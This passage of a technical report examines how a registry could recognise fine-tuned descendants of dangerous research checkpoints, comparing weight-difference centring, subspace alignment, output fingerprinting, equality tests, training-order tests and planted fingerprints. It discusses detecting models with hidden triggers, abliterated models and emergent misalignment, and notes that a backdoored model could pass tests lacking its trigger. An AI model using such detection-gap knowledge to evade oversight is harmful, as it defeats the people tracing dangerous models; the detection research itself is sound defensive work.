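z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

In three cases where Khilar tried both the raw and standardised scores on the same weights, the standardised score ranked a piece of the secret phrase first every time, and the raw score never did. Six clean models were enough, five for the averages and one as a reference, and they didn't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect. This is encouraging for a registry, since harmless fine-tunes of a popular base are easy to find. However, Khilar did not test descent, and the models had at most about half a billion parameters and all learned one artificial task.

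### Subtracting the sibling average

The same idea carries over to weight differences. Suppose that every fine-tune of a base has a shared part of length 0.6, in a direction c, and a private part of length 0.8 in a direction of its own. All the directions are at right angles, so each weight difference has length 1:

- listed checkpoint: 0.6c + 0.8a
- sibling: 0.6c + 0.8b
- descendant: 0.6c + 0.8a + 0.8d

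The sibling's cosine with the listed checkpoint is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, all of it from the base. The descendant has length √1.64 ≈ 1.28 and an inner product of 1 with the listed checkpoint, so their cosine is 1/1.28 ≈ 0.78.

Averaging many siblings leaves only 0.6c, because the private parts cancel. Subtracting that average from each model, which statisticians call centring, changes the picture:

| Compared with the listed checkpoint | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
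|---|---|---|
| Sibling | 0.36 | 0 |
| Descendant, new training of length 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Descendant, new training of length 2.6 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

In the last row, a descendant with a lot of further training has the same raw cosine as a harmless sibling, so no threshold on the raw cosine can separate them. After centring, the descendant scores 0.29 and the sibling scores 0.

An average over only a few siblings still contains some of what is unique to each, and subtracting it adds the same leftover to every model. In this example, averaging n siblings gives any two unrelated models a cosine of 1/(n + 1) after the subtraction, which is 0.17 for five siblings and 0.01 for a hundred. This constant offset does no harm if the investigator compares the suspect with other siblings that had the same average subtracted but were not included in it.

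The spread among those siblings also matters. If their raw cosines with the listed checkpoint average 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a suspect at 0.78 is more than eight standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is only about two above, and a registry that compared thousands of siblings would probably find some that high.

### Models trained at a different learning rate

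Centring goes wrong if the suspect's weights moved much more or much less than those of the siblings in the average. Khilar found this with harmless models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Khilar set the detection threshold at the highest score among clean models held back for that purpose. Two of six other clean models exceeded it, by 5% and 6%, and both had been trained at the low learning rate. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight difference to the typical size for a clean fine-tune before comparing them. None of the six then exceeded the threshold, and the method still caught every model in that run with a hidden trigger.

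The same thing happens in the worked example when two harmless siblings have weight differences a quarter of the usual length, 0.15c + 0.2b and 0.15c + 0.2e. Subtracting the usual average of 0.6c leaves −0.45c + 0.2b and −0.45c + 0.2e, which have a cosine of 0.84 although the models share only their base. If a registry listed a lightly trained checkpoint and compared models to it after subtracting the average of heavily trained siblings, every lightly trained hobby model would look like a match. Scaling each weight difference to length 1 before subtracting the average brings the cosine back to 0.

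Rescaling costs little in sensitivity here. The descendant with new training of length 0.8 scores 0.70 against its parent instead of 0.71.

Khilar's result shows that the training recipe alone can cause a harmless model to be flagged, but six models are too few to show that rescaling solves the problem. A test that wrongly flags 39% of harmless models would still flag none of six about one time in twenty.

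### How much real siblings overlap

The 0.36 in the example is invented, and few published figures could replace it. Most available cosines come from repeat runs, in which a team trains the same base on the same data and changes only the random seed. The resulting models are also siblings, because neither comes from the other.

The lowest figure comes from *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which uses LoRA to make models predict brain activity. Across 15 seeds, the typical cosine between two repeat runs was 0.026, although the changes they made to the model's predictions correlated at 0.93. The two models had learned nearly the same thing but stored it in nearly unrelated weights. The paper attributes this to LoRA's form. The weight difference BA can respond only to the input directions in A, which start out random and hardly change during training.

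That explanation implies that two developers' weight differences could overlap much more if both started from the same A, for instance because both left a default seed unchanged. Their weight differences would then respond to the same input directions. So the sibling population should include some models made with popular training software at its default settings.

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports higher cosines. The study repeated the low-rank fine-tuning of three image-and-text models on two datasets with three seeds each, giving 18 pairs of repeat runs. Their weight differences had cosines of 0.14 to 0.24, while a measure of how training changed the models' behaviour agreed at 0.93 to 0.97.

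Even a cosine of 0.14 is far above chance, since two random lists of a million numbers typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.001. A test of the null hypothesis that these weight differences are as unrelated as random numbers would reject it for these repeat runs, so siblings have to serve as the comparison here too.

Altaf provides the best evidence on full fine-tuning, where training can change every weight. The comparison there is between directions, not whole weight differences. For each matrix, Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of two weight differences, U_A and U_B, and computed

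overlap = ‖U_AᵀU_B‖² / 16

This measure is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space. The models were Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned on instructions, Wikipedia articles or Python code. The repeat runs used a different seed and a different sample of the data.

| Pair of fine-tunes | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, repeat run | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
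| Different kinds of data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Random directions, for comparison | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Siblings trained on entirely different material overlap four to six times as much as would be expected by chance, which supports Khilar's point that some directions belong to the base. On Qwen, a model trained on Wikipedia and one trained on instructions overlap about two thirds as much as two instruction models do. On SmolLM2, the type of data matters far more. A registry therefore can't assume that sibling similarity measured on one base holds for another.

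(These overlaps are not cosines either. They leave out how strong each direction is and whether the two models push it the same way.)

One of Altaf's control experiments is particularly relevant to dangerous research models. Altaf trained Qwen on 10,000 pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair. A control model was trained on the same pairs, but with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of them, so there was no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the model trained on the original pairs favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%. This gap barely showed in the weight differences, where the original model overlapped with the control at 0.27 and with a repeat of itself at 0.28.

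Research teams often train a harmless control on nearly the same text as the dangerous model. Betley and colleagues, for example, trained one on conversations in which users request insecure code for a security class. Altaf's result suggests that such a control could be as close to the listed checkpoint as a second copy of the dangerous model trained from scratch. The result comes from one experiment on one small model with fairly weak preference training, and half of the control's training pairs were identical to the real model's. But the sibling population should certainly include the team's own controls.

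### How much descendants overlap with their ancestors

Descendants would be easy to recognise if their cosines with the listed checkpoint were always much higher than a sibling's. Wang and colleagues have measurements for a real chain of descent. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, then trained the result to use a search engine, then to handle e-commerce customer service, and finally to follow detailed instructions. Each checkpoint in the chain is an ancestor of all the later ones. These are the cosines between their weight differences from the original base:

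| Ancestor | Descendant | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Search | 0.22 |
| Mathematics | E-commerce | about 0.08 |
| Mathematics | Instruction following | about 0.08 |
| Search | E-commerce | about 0.57 |
| Search | Instruction following | about 0.57 |
| E-commerce | Instruction following | 0.98 |

The wide range mostly reflects how much training came after the ancestor. If later training changes the weights in a direction unrelated to the ancestor's weight difference, and that change is r times as long, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²). A cosine of 0.98 means r is about 0.2, and 0.08 means r is about 12. The mathematics stage used only reinforcement learning, which moved the weights slightly, while the next two stages began with ordinary training on examples, which moved them much further.

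The mathematics checkpoint has a cosine of 0.08 with its own later descendants, which is lower than the 0.14 to 0.24 between repeat runs in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that no fixed cosine threshold will work for every base and every listed checkpoint. A threshold low enough to catch a heavily trained descendant may also catch siblings that had similar training.

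The second measure, p, should do better on such descendants because it stays near 1 no matter how much unrelated training follows. Whether it separates them from siblings depends on how well the centring has worked. Suppose a harmless sibling's weight difference is 12 times as long as the listed checkpoint's. If centring leaves a cosine of 0.2 between the two differences, the sibling's p is 2.4, higher than a real descendant's. If it leaves only 0.004, the sibling's p is about 0.05, and the descendant is easy to tell apart.

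Wang and colleagues give some reason to hope for the lower figure. They isolated what reinforcement learning added at each stage, and the cosines between the four additions were all 0.004 or less in absolute value. However, the additions started from different points along the chain, so they are not true siblings, and they cover four very different tasks. They also trained a separate expert on each task directly from the base. These experts are siblings, and their weight differences point in clearly distinct directions in a two-dimensional plot.

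### Subspace alignment

Subspace alignment, the second measure from Chen and colleagues, compares the directions that matrices amplify instead of the matrices' overall size. It works on the full weights and needs no subtraction.

For each weight matrix, the method computes the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and keeps the first 256 columns of U, which are the output directions that the matrix amplifies most. For models a and b, it then forms

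C = U₂₅₆(a)ᵀ U₂₅₆(b)

The singular values of C are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. If both models amplify the same 256-dimensional space, they are all 1. Chen and colleagues average the three smallest:

S = (σ₂₅₄ + σ₂₅₅ + σ₂₅₆) / 3

For each of the seven kinds of matrix, they then average S over the three layers where it is lowest, and then they average the seven results. The score therefore measures the layers where two models agree least, so it shows small changes that an overall average would hide.

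Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on increasingly large subsets of the Alpaca dataset, each containing the smaller ones, and comparing each fine-tuned model with the base.

| Share of Alpaca | Training examples | Subspace alignment with the base |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,200 | 0.976 |
| 25% | 13,000 | 0.935 |
| 50% | 26,000 | 0.903 |
| 100% | 52,000 | 0.889 |

This score is more sensitive than the older ones, which barely changed with any of this training. Developers' own releases, which had more training, score lower still. The score is 0.814 between Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version, and 0.208 between Qwen3-4B and its Instruct version. These values depend on how many of the smallest singular values are averaged. For the model trained on all of Alpaca, using only the smallest gives 0.637, and using the smallest twenty gives 0.979.

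But the score measures how far a model has moved from its base, not in which direction. Chen and colleagues also scored three reasoning models that another team had built on Qwen3-14B, two with different kinds of worked examples and one with reinforcement learning. Their scores against the base were 0.360, 0.358 and 0.356. An investigator who measured 0.358 on an unknown model could not tell which of the three it was, or whether it was any of them. Even rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits per weight, without any further training, gives a score of 0.357.

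An investigator could compute the score between a suspect and the listed checkpoint instead of between each model and the base. This would have the same problem as AWM, because a lightly trained sibling can be closer to the listed checkpoint than a heavily trained descendant is. In their list of pairs with a common base, Chen and colleagues compare each derivative with that base, so the list has no scores between siblings.

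Subspace alignment is still useful for choosing controls. Siblings that have moved about as far from the base as the suspect make a fairer comparison than siblings that have barely moved, as Khilar's learning-rate result illustrates.

### The missing test against many siblings

No published study appears to have tested one listed checkpoint against a large population of harmless siblings. Several come near it and stop short.

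*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares seven lineage tests on small models of known ancestry. Each original model has 15 descendants, made by further training, rounding and other changes. Plain cosine similarity between full weights reached an AUROC of 1.0, matching the paper's own, more elaborate method. The negatives for each original were eight separately trained models and three that had learned to imitate its outputs, and none was a sibling built on the same base.

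*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) addresses a question closer to the registry's, namely whether a test can reject a false claim that one model descends from another. Its method reached an AUROC of 0.977 on a family of Llama 3 models. An older method did worse, and the paper suggests this is because models in one family can have similar weights or outputs without direct descent. An AUROC of 0.977 is good enough to settle a single dispute, but a test with that score could still wrongly flag dozens of models for a base with a few thousand derivatives.

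A proper test would also need to include siblings trained on other harmful data, which may be harder to reject than random harmless models from the web. Those harmless models would mostly differ from a listed checkpoint in their data, recipe and amount of training, so they are easy to reject. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) looked for the weights responsible for emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. In all three models it examined, the sets of weights overlapped across the three datasets. The overlap shows only that the changes lie in similar places, and they may still point in different directions. Even so, a misaligned sibling could score above ordinary siblings because of its similar training, and an investigator who had only harmless controls might mistake the higher score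 for evidence that the model descends from the listed checkpoint.

The research team that makes a dangerous checkpoint is best placed to supply related models that are hard to tell apart from it, because the team has the data and the training script. It could repeat the training with new seeds and other learning rates, train harmless controls on nearly the same text, and add the weight differences of all these models to the registry alongside the listed checkpoint's.

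## Matching a model when only its outputs can be seen

Subtracting a base from a suspect requires the suspect's weights, which the operator often keeps private. An examiner can then reach the suspect only through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets a program send text and receive a reply. The examiner can choose the prompts, repeat them and collect the answers. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. Because the restriction applies only to the suspect, the examiner can still run the listed checkpoint and its siblings on the same prompts and compute how likely each was to write the suspect's answers.

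Outputs contain less information about a model than its weights do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the non-linear functions inside the network, which compress what passes through them, so different weights can produce nearly the same answer. They therefore replace a few words in a prompt with near-synonyms and measure how the answer changes, because they calculate that the rate of change retains more information about the weights than the answer itself. *SetPrint* (2026) also compares changes in answers. Both methods try to identify a model's origin, which a dangerous fine-tune shares with harmless models built on the same base.

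The operator's settings also make matching harder, because they change the text without changing the model. Most services put hidden instructions (a system prompt) in front of the user's message and choose a temperature, which sets how random the answers are.

### How accuracy falls as models get closer

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, measured how well a simple classifier can identify which model wrote a single answer. They gave 799 open-ended prompts to 19 models from eight families. From each answer they extracted its length and formatting, its grammar and range of vocabulary, its most distinctive words and letter sequences, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. They trained the classifier on the answers to four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, repeating this so that each fifth was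 used once for testing.

| Candidates | Accuracy per answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, one from each family | 81% | 12.5% |
| Two Llama models | 61–72% | 50% |
| Two models from another single family | 62–94% | 50% |
| A large model and a smaller one distilled from it | 75–99.6% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B with and without a LoRA | 68–70% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with and without a LoRA | 58–60% | 50% |
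| The same Qwen LoRA at two neighbouring strengths | 55–57% | 50% |
| The same Llama LoRA at two neighbouring strengths | 51–53% | 50% |

(The LoRA rows are averages over many comparisons, and each range covers four kinds of evidence used separately. The other rows use all the evidence together.)

The 81% is a much stronger result than the 72% because the classifier chose among eight models instead of two. The hardest Llama pair to distinguish was the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and the easiest was a Llama 3.1 and a Llama 4. Differences in training seem to matter more than differences in size. The distilled models were fairly easy to tell from the larger models they were trained to imitate, so closely related models don't necessarily produce similar text.

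The LoRA experiment comes closest to a registry's problem. The team trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, one on each of two sets of mathematics problems, using 1,200 examples per adapter. They then varied how much of the adapter they added to the base:

W_α = W₀ + αΔW

Here the adapter's strength, α, took eight values from 0 (the base itself) to 1 (the full adapter). The higher the strength, the more easily the classifier could tell the adapted model from its base. But it could hardly tell neighbouring strengths of the Llama adapters apart, and did only slightly better on Qwen.

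Confusing a strength of 0.8 with one of 1.0 wouldn't matter for a registry, because both models contain the same weight difference, but confusing two adapters trained on different data would. Modarres and colleagues didn't test for that second error. Each of their 52 comparisons is between a model and either its own base or its own neighbouring strength, and none compares one adapter with the other. Still, if a Llama adapter is hard to tell from its base, two light adapters on that base are probably hard to tell from each other.

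### Adding up many answers

A weak signal in each answer can become a strong one over hundreds of answers. Suppose the suspect must be one of two models, and the classifier picks the right one 55% of the time. The examiner collects n answers and goes with the majority. If the answers are independent, the number of correct picks has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy per answer. For the majority to be wrong only 1% of the time, the mean has to lie 2.33 standard deviations above n/2, which gives

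n ≈ 2.33² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.55 this is about 540 answers.

| Accuracy per answer | Answers needed for a 1% error |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 30 |
| 60% | 130 |
| 55% | 540 |
| 51.5% | 6,000 |

Halving the margin over guessing roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. At 55% accuracy, reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in 100,000 raises the number little more than threefold, to about 1,800.

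Real answers aren't independent, however, and the classifier's mistakes tend to cluster. Modarres and colleagues trained it on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which had 40 prompts for each of five kinds of task. It recognised Gemma-4-31B in all 40 of its explanations, but in only 5 of 40 answers that combined several source notes. Across all eight models, accuracy was 95% on requests for advice or argument and 36% on requests to rewrite a passage, which leaves a model little freedom. So if an examiner sends hundreds of similar prompts, the classifier may repeat the same mistake on many of the answers. A hidden system prompt can also cause the same mistake on every answer.

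Even a slight dependence is expensive. If the classifier's successes on any two answers have a correlation of r, then n answers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.01, the 540 answers are worth about 85, and the error is around 18% instead of 1%. Collecting more hardly helps, because the total can never be worth more than 1/r, or 100 independent answers, which leaves an error of about 16%. An examiner would do better to vary the prompts, and to measure the error on whole models that the classifier has never seen instead of on single answers.

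### Suspects that are not on the list

All of these accuracies apply to a closed set, where the true model is among the candidates. Modarres and colleagues list this as a limitation. It is a serious one for a registry, because most suspects will be sibling models that nobody has collected.

In a closed set, extra evidence can make a false match more likely. Suppose the candidates are the listed checkpoint and one harmless sibling, but the suspect is a second harmless sibling. If its answers look like the listed checkpoint's 55% of the time, an examiner with 540 independent answers has a 99% chance of wrongly matching it to the listed checkpoint, yet the calculated error would be 1%.

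The best measurements of this problem come from *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026). Its method prompts a model to write a random sequence of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, or "car" and "sun". Models do this badly, each in its own way. The method computes 57 statistics for each sequence, many from a standard suite for testing random number generators, and trains a classifier on these statistics.

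The team tested it on 237 variants of 25 open-weight models. The variants differed in temperature, system prompt or compression, and five were abliterated, meaning their weights had been edited to remove refusals. When every variant was on the list, 32 queries were enough to identify the right one 77% of the time. The rate for abliterated models was about the same, at 75%. This is encouraging because fingerprints designed to prove ownership tend to treat an abliterated model as the original.

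The team then left 10% of the variants off the list and tested whether the method would flag them as new. It flagged only 41% of them and matched the rest to variants on the list. When it flagged a variant as new, it was right 23% of the time. These figures depend on a threshold that the team set without access to any real unlisted variants. A registry would have to set its threshold the same way.

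The errors came from confusing close relatives. For 91% of the unlisted samples, the listed variant that the classifier chose differed in just one respect, such as the system prompt. When the team made every unlisted variant differ from all the listed ones in at least two respects, the AUROC for spotting new variants rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Unknown siblings of a listed checkpoint are also close relatives, but most of the variants in this test shared identical weights and differed only in their settings, so the 59% doesn't estimate how often a registry would wrongly flag a sibling. A suspect wrongly matched to a harmless entry also wouldn't be flagged, which is a good reason to keep many harmless models on the list.

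*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) has each candidate model continue or follow up on the suspect's own answers, which reduces the influence of the hidden system prompt. It named the right model out of 27 candidates 81% of the time, across 18 system prompts. It uses a different rule for suspects outside the list, accepting the best candidate only if it beats the runner-up by some margin. A wider margin rejects more unknown models but also more correct matches. The rule would work badly on a list full of siblings, since a real copy of a listed checkpoint would probably resemble several of them and have no clear lead. Li and colleagues also tested two fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B as suspects, counting it as a success if the method named the base, which it did in 8 of 12 settings.

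### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

A two-sample test needs no list of candidates. It compares a set of answers from the suspect model with a set from the listed checkpoint to check whether the same model could have produced both. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops such a test for customers who want to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises.

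The test gives any two answers to the same prompt a similarity score, k, which is the number of positions at which they have the same token. It then computes

MMD = (average k within pile 1) + (average k within pile 2) − 2 × (average k between the piles)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If two answers from the same pile agree at 12 positions on average, and two from different piles agree at 10, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. If one model wrote both piles, it should be close to zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the piles many times and recompute it. (Gao and colleagues mostly drew both piles from the reference model instead, which serves the same purpose.)

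With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77% against compressed and watermarked models, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It could also tell the original Llama 3 8B from a copy fine-tuned for one pass through 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were fragments of Wikipedia. The team checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

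A rejection shows only that the suspect, as served, doesn't write exactly as the listed checkpoint does. The suspect could still be dangerous, because compressing the listed checkpoint or training it further can change its output enough for the test to reject sameness, and a registry is meant to catch both kinds of model. Even the software that runs the model can affect the result. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large MMD values between instances of the same model and attributed them to differences in that software.

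If the test finds no difference between two models, that is also weak evidence that they are the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that the test's power on small compressed models was below 20% and often close to 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. An unchanged copy of the listed checkpoint passes 95% of the time. If the test has 77% power against a typical sibling, that sibling passes 23% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is the listed checkpoint rather than that sibling by 0.95/0.23, or about 4. Among a thousand such siblings, about 230 would pass. Testing more answers would raise the power and let fewer siblings pass, but nobody has measured this test's power between two siblings.

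The choice of prompts also limits the result, because a model with a hidden trigger, like those in *Sleeper Agents*, could pass for a harmless one if none of the prompts contain the trigger.

The MMD also measures distance, so a registry could use it without requiring an exact match. The examiner would check whether the suspect is unusually close to the listed checkpoint compared with many siblings. As with the weights, a heavily trained descendant might still be further from the checkpoint than a lightly trained sibling.

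### Using the order of the training data

Similar outputs are ambiguous evidence because models built on the same base share so much. The order in which a model saw its training examples is less ambiguous, since it is usually random and specific to one training run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on this order. The test relies on language models remembering recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The title compares this to a palimpsest, a manuscript that has been scraped and written over but keeps traces of the older text.

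The tester needs a record of which example came when. The test then has three steps:

1. Take a sample of the training examples and compute how likely the suspect is to produce each one.
2. Divide by the likelihood under an unrelated reference model, since some texts are easier to predict than others for any model.
3. Rank the examples by this ratio and correlate the ranking with their order in training.

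If the suspect model is independent of that training run, the order is random with respect to it, and the expected correlation is zero. The tester can therefore calculate a p-value without collecting other models, and the p-value is valid whatever the training data was.

Similar training data alone can't cause a match here, though it can in tests that compare answers. For example, Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the next-word test of Nikolić and colleagues to two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same data. The two models agreed on 80% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tune on only 77%.

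The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples, but with enough of them it works well. The team tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data, and the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The test can also work on text alone, by checking whether the suspect continues a training passage with the right next token. With three million passages from OLMo-7B's training and one attempt at each, the p-value was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The team estimated that a typical test using token probabilities would cost about $179 at one commercial model's May 2025 prices.

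None of this separates siblings, because it tests for the order of the base's pretraining data, which every fine-tune inherits. A registry would have to test for the order of the listed checkpoint's own fine-tuning data. A harmless sibling should show no trace of that order, and neither should a dangerous model that a second team trained on the same dataset in a different order. Two teams that keep the same software's default random seed might get the same order, so the makers of a listed checkpoint should choose a fresh seed. Testing for fine-tuning order is the only output-based test that could have a known false-positive rate among siblings without anyone having to collect them.

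Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test only on training orders from pretraining or from small models they trained from scratch on children's stories. They did not try it on fine-tuning data, but they say it applies to any phase of training with shuffled data, including training after pretraining.

Whether the test would work in practice depends mostly on the size of the dataset. To reach a p-value of 10⁻⁵ with n examples, the correlation has to be about 4.3/√n. For the 6,000 examples of insecure code that Betley and colleagues used, that means a correlation of at least 0.055, near the top of the range that Kuditipudi and colleagues observed. At a correlation of 0.01, the test would need about 180,000 examples. Longer examples give a clearer signal, and it also helps that the listed checkpoint was trained on the fine-tuning data last. A good reference model would also help a great deal.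 In one test on a Pythia model, the p-value was 0.2 without a reference, 0.008 with a Llama model and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a Pythia model trained on nearly the same data in another order. The team that makes a listed checkpoint could produce such a reference by repeating the fine-tuning with the data reshuffled.

Repeat runs allow a second test, which needs only text from the suspect model. The examiner computes how likely that text is under the listed checkpoint and under each repeat. Text from a copy of the listed checkpoint should be more likely under that checkpoint than under the repeats, but there is no reason to expect this of text from an unrelated sibling.

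Kuditipudi and colleagues tried something close to this on siblings. The developers of OLMo 2 had trained three models from one checkpoint on the same 50 billion tokens, each in a different order. The team generated 640 tokens of text from one of these models and compared the text's likelihood under all three. At 7 billion parameters, the median p-value was 0.001, though in a quarter of trials it was above 0.06. So a few hundred words can sometimes distinguish siblings that differ only in the order of their data. But 50 billion tokens is far more than a typical fine-tune uses, and the suspect was an unmodified copy. On the small story models, further training the suspect on as little as 1% of the original amount of data removed the test's power.

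With only two repeats for comparison, those p-values are rough. An exact p-value as low as 0.01 would require 99 repeats. Repeating even the last part of pretraining that many times would take a great deal of compute, but repeating a LoRA fine-tune on 6,000 examples might not.

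## Planting an identifier before a research checkpoint leaves the lab

A research team can plant an identifier in its model instead of relying on traces that training happened to leave. Before the checkpoint leaves the lab, the team trains it to give particular answers to a set of secret prompts, and files the prompts and answers with the registry. To test a suspect model, the registry sends it the prompts and counts how many of the planted answers come back. This works on hosted models as well as downloaded ones.

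*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), calls such planted identifiers invasive fingerprints, and calls those a model already has intrinsic. Siblings inherit many intrinsic fingerprints from the base but not the planted pairs, so a harmless sibling can match the pairs only by chance, and the registry can calculate how often that should happen.

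### The chance of a false match

Suppose the registry holds 20 secret prompts, and a harmless model gives the planted answer to each one 1% of the time. If the matches are independent, the probability of five or more is

P(X ≥ 5) = Σⱼ C(20, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99²⁰⁻ʲ, for j from 5 to 20

There are 15,504 ways to choose which five prompts match, and each has a probability of about 0.86 × 10⁻¹⁰. The probability of exactly five matches is therefore 1.33 per million, and including six or more matches raises the total to 1.37 per million. If the registry tested all 170,000 or so Qwen derivatives, it would expect about 0.2 false matches.

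The result depends heavily on the 1%.

| Chance of a match per prompt | Models with five or more matches, per million |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 |
| 3% | 260 |
| 10% | 43,000 |
| 30% | 760,000 |

The same sum gives the true-positive rate. A descendant that still gives 30% of the planted answers reaches the threshold 76% of the time.

Some published match rates are above 1% and others are below it. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use ten prompts and require two matches. They measured a less than one in a thousand chance that an unmarked model matches on any given prompt, which implies at most 45 false matches per million models.

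Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, got less uniform results with a different kind of identifier. They train a model to end its answers on one subject with sentences that follow a few private patterns, such as a calculation followed by "the result comes to" and a number. Three unmarked models produced no matches on 300 mathematics questions. On medical questions, the same three models matched 6%, 7% and 10% of the time, presumably because doctors' conclusions often follow those patterns anyway. People running a registry therefore can't assume that a match rate measured on one set of prompts will hold for another.

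### Siblings share the base's habits

The calculation also assumes that matches are independent, which isn't true of sibling models. They inherit their phrasing and many of their mistakes from the base, and many are fine-tuned on the same few public datasets.

Suppose 99% of siblings match each prompt 0.7% of the time, but the remaining 1% learned a clipped style that produces each planted answer 30% of the time. The average match rate is still 1%. But about three quarters of the models with the clipped style reach five matches, so the registry would wrongly flag about 7,600 harmless models per million instead of 1.4.

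The possible answers in Russinovich and colleagues' scheme include "Sure" and "Absolutely". Another model built on the same base and trained to open every reply with "Sure" would match every prompt whose expected answer is "Sure".

Before using any pair of prompt and planned answer, the team has to test it on the base and on siblings, the other models built on that base. If none of 300 randomly chosen siblings gives the planned answer to a prompt, the match rate for that prompt is below 1% with 95% confidence. The siblings should include models trained on popular datasets and the team's own harmless controls. The team should also count matches for each model, because a sibling that matches three prompts is a warning sign, and an average over all siblings would hide it.

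### Choosing answers that are unusual but sensible

A random answer, such as "teapot" to a question about Germany, would almost never occur by chance. But teaching a model many of these answers to ordinary questions damages it, because they are so far from what it would otherwise write. Using gibberish prompts does less damage, but the operator of a hosted model can easily spot them and refuse to answer.

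Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, look for a compromise. A language model writes ordinary-looking English prompts of 16 tokens. For each prompt, the team then takes these steps:

1. List every possible next token in order of its probability under the original model.
2. Go down the list until the tokens so far have a combined probability of 80%. This group is called the nucleus.
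3. Pick one of the next three tokens at random. That token is the planted answer.

This method is called Perinucleus sampling, after the region just outside a cell's nucleus. One such pair is the question "What is the official language of Germany?" and the answer "Deutsch". The original model's most likely token is always inside the nucleus, so the model can never give the planted answer if it always picks its most likely token. On average, the original model gives the planted answer a probability of 1.4%.

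The random pick also deals with much of the problem of shared habits. If the team picks from k candidates and keeps the pick secret, a harmless model matches with a probability of at most 1/k, whatever its habits are. Since the picks for different prompts are independent, this remains true for each prompt however many others the model has matched. Nasery and colleagues derive a limit on the false-positive rate for a test with M pairs that flags any model with more than m matches:

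false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With three candidates and 1,024 pairs, setting m at 426 keeps the rate below one in a million. A small set needs more candidates per prompt. With ten candidates and 20 prompts, at most 0.7 harmless models per million would reach 11 matches. This threshold is six matches higher than in the first calculation, but the bound no longer depends on the 1% figure or on siblings behaving independently. Benchmark scores stayed flat as Nasery and colleagues raised k to ten.

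The team should test the prompts on sibling models before making the random pick, and drop any prompt for which a sibling gives one of the candidate answers. If the team picked first and then dropped only the pairs whose chosen answer turned up, the surviving answers would no longer be a random pick.

Second, the limit is an average over all the picks the team might have made. Siblings that answer alike will all match or all fail, so an unlucky set of picks could produce thousands of false matches. The team should run the finished set on the base and a batch of siblings, and replace the whole set if any model comes near the threshold.

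### How many pairs fit, and how many survive

Nasery and colleagues trained 24,576 pairs into Llama 3.1 8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. When the pairs consisted of English prompts with random answers, performance fell markedly after 256 pairs.

To limit the damage, they move the weights three quarters of the way back towards the original model's after each training step, and they mix text from the original model into the training data. The table shows the results for 1,024 pairs. The benchmark score is an average over several standard tests, and the last column gives the share of pairs that still worked after the marked model was fine-tuned on Alpaca.

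| Planted answers | Damage limits | Benchmark score | Pairs surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 40% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 9% |
| Just outside the nucleus | No | 58.0 | 97% |
| Just outside the nucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

A team that cares more about recognising its model than about a few benchmark points might choose the third row. Even 77% survival leaves about 790 working pairs, far above the threshold of 426. When 8,192 pairs were planted, the survival rate was lower, at just over 60%, but that left more than 4,900 working pairs.

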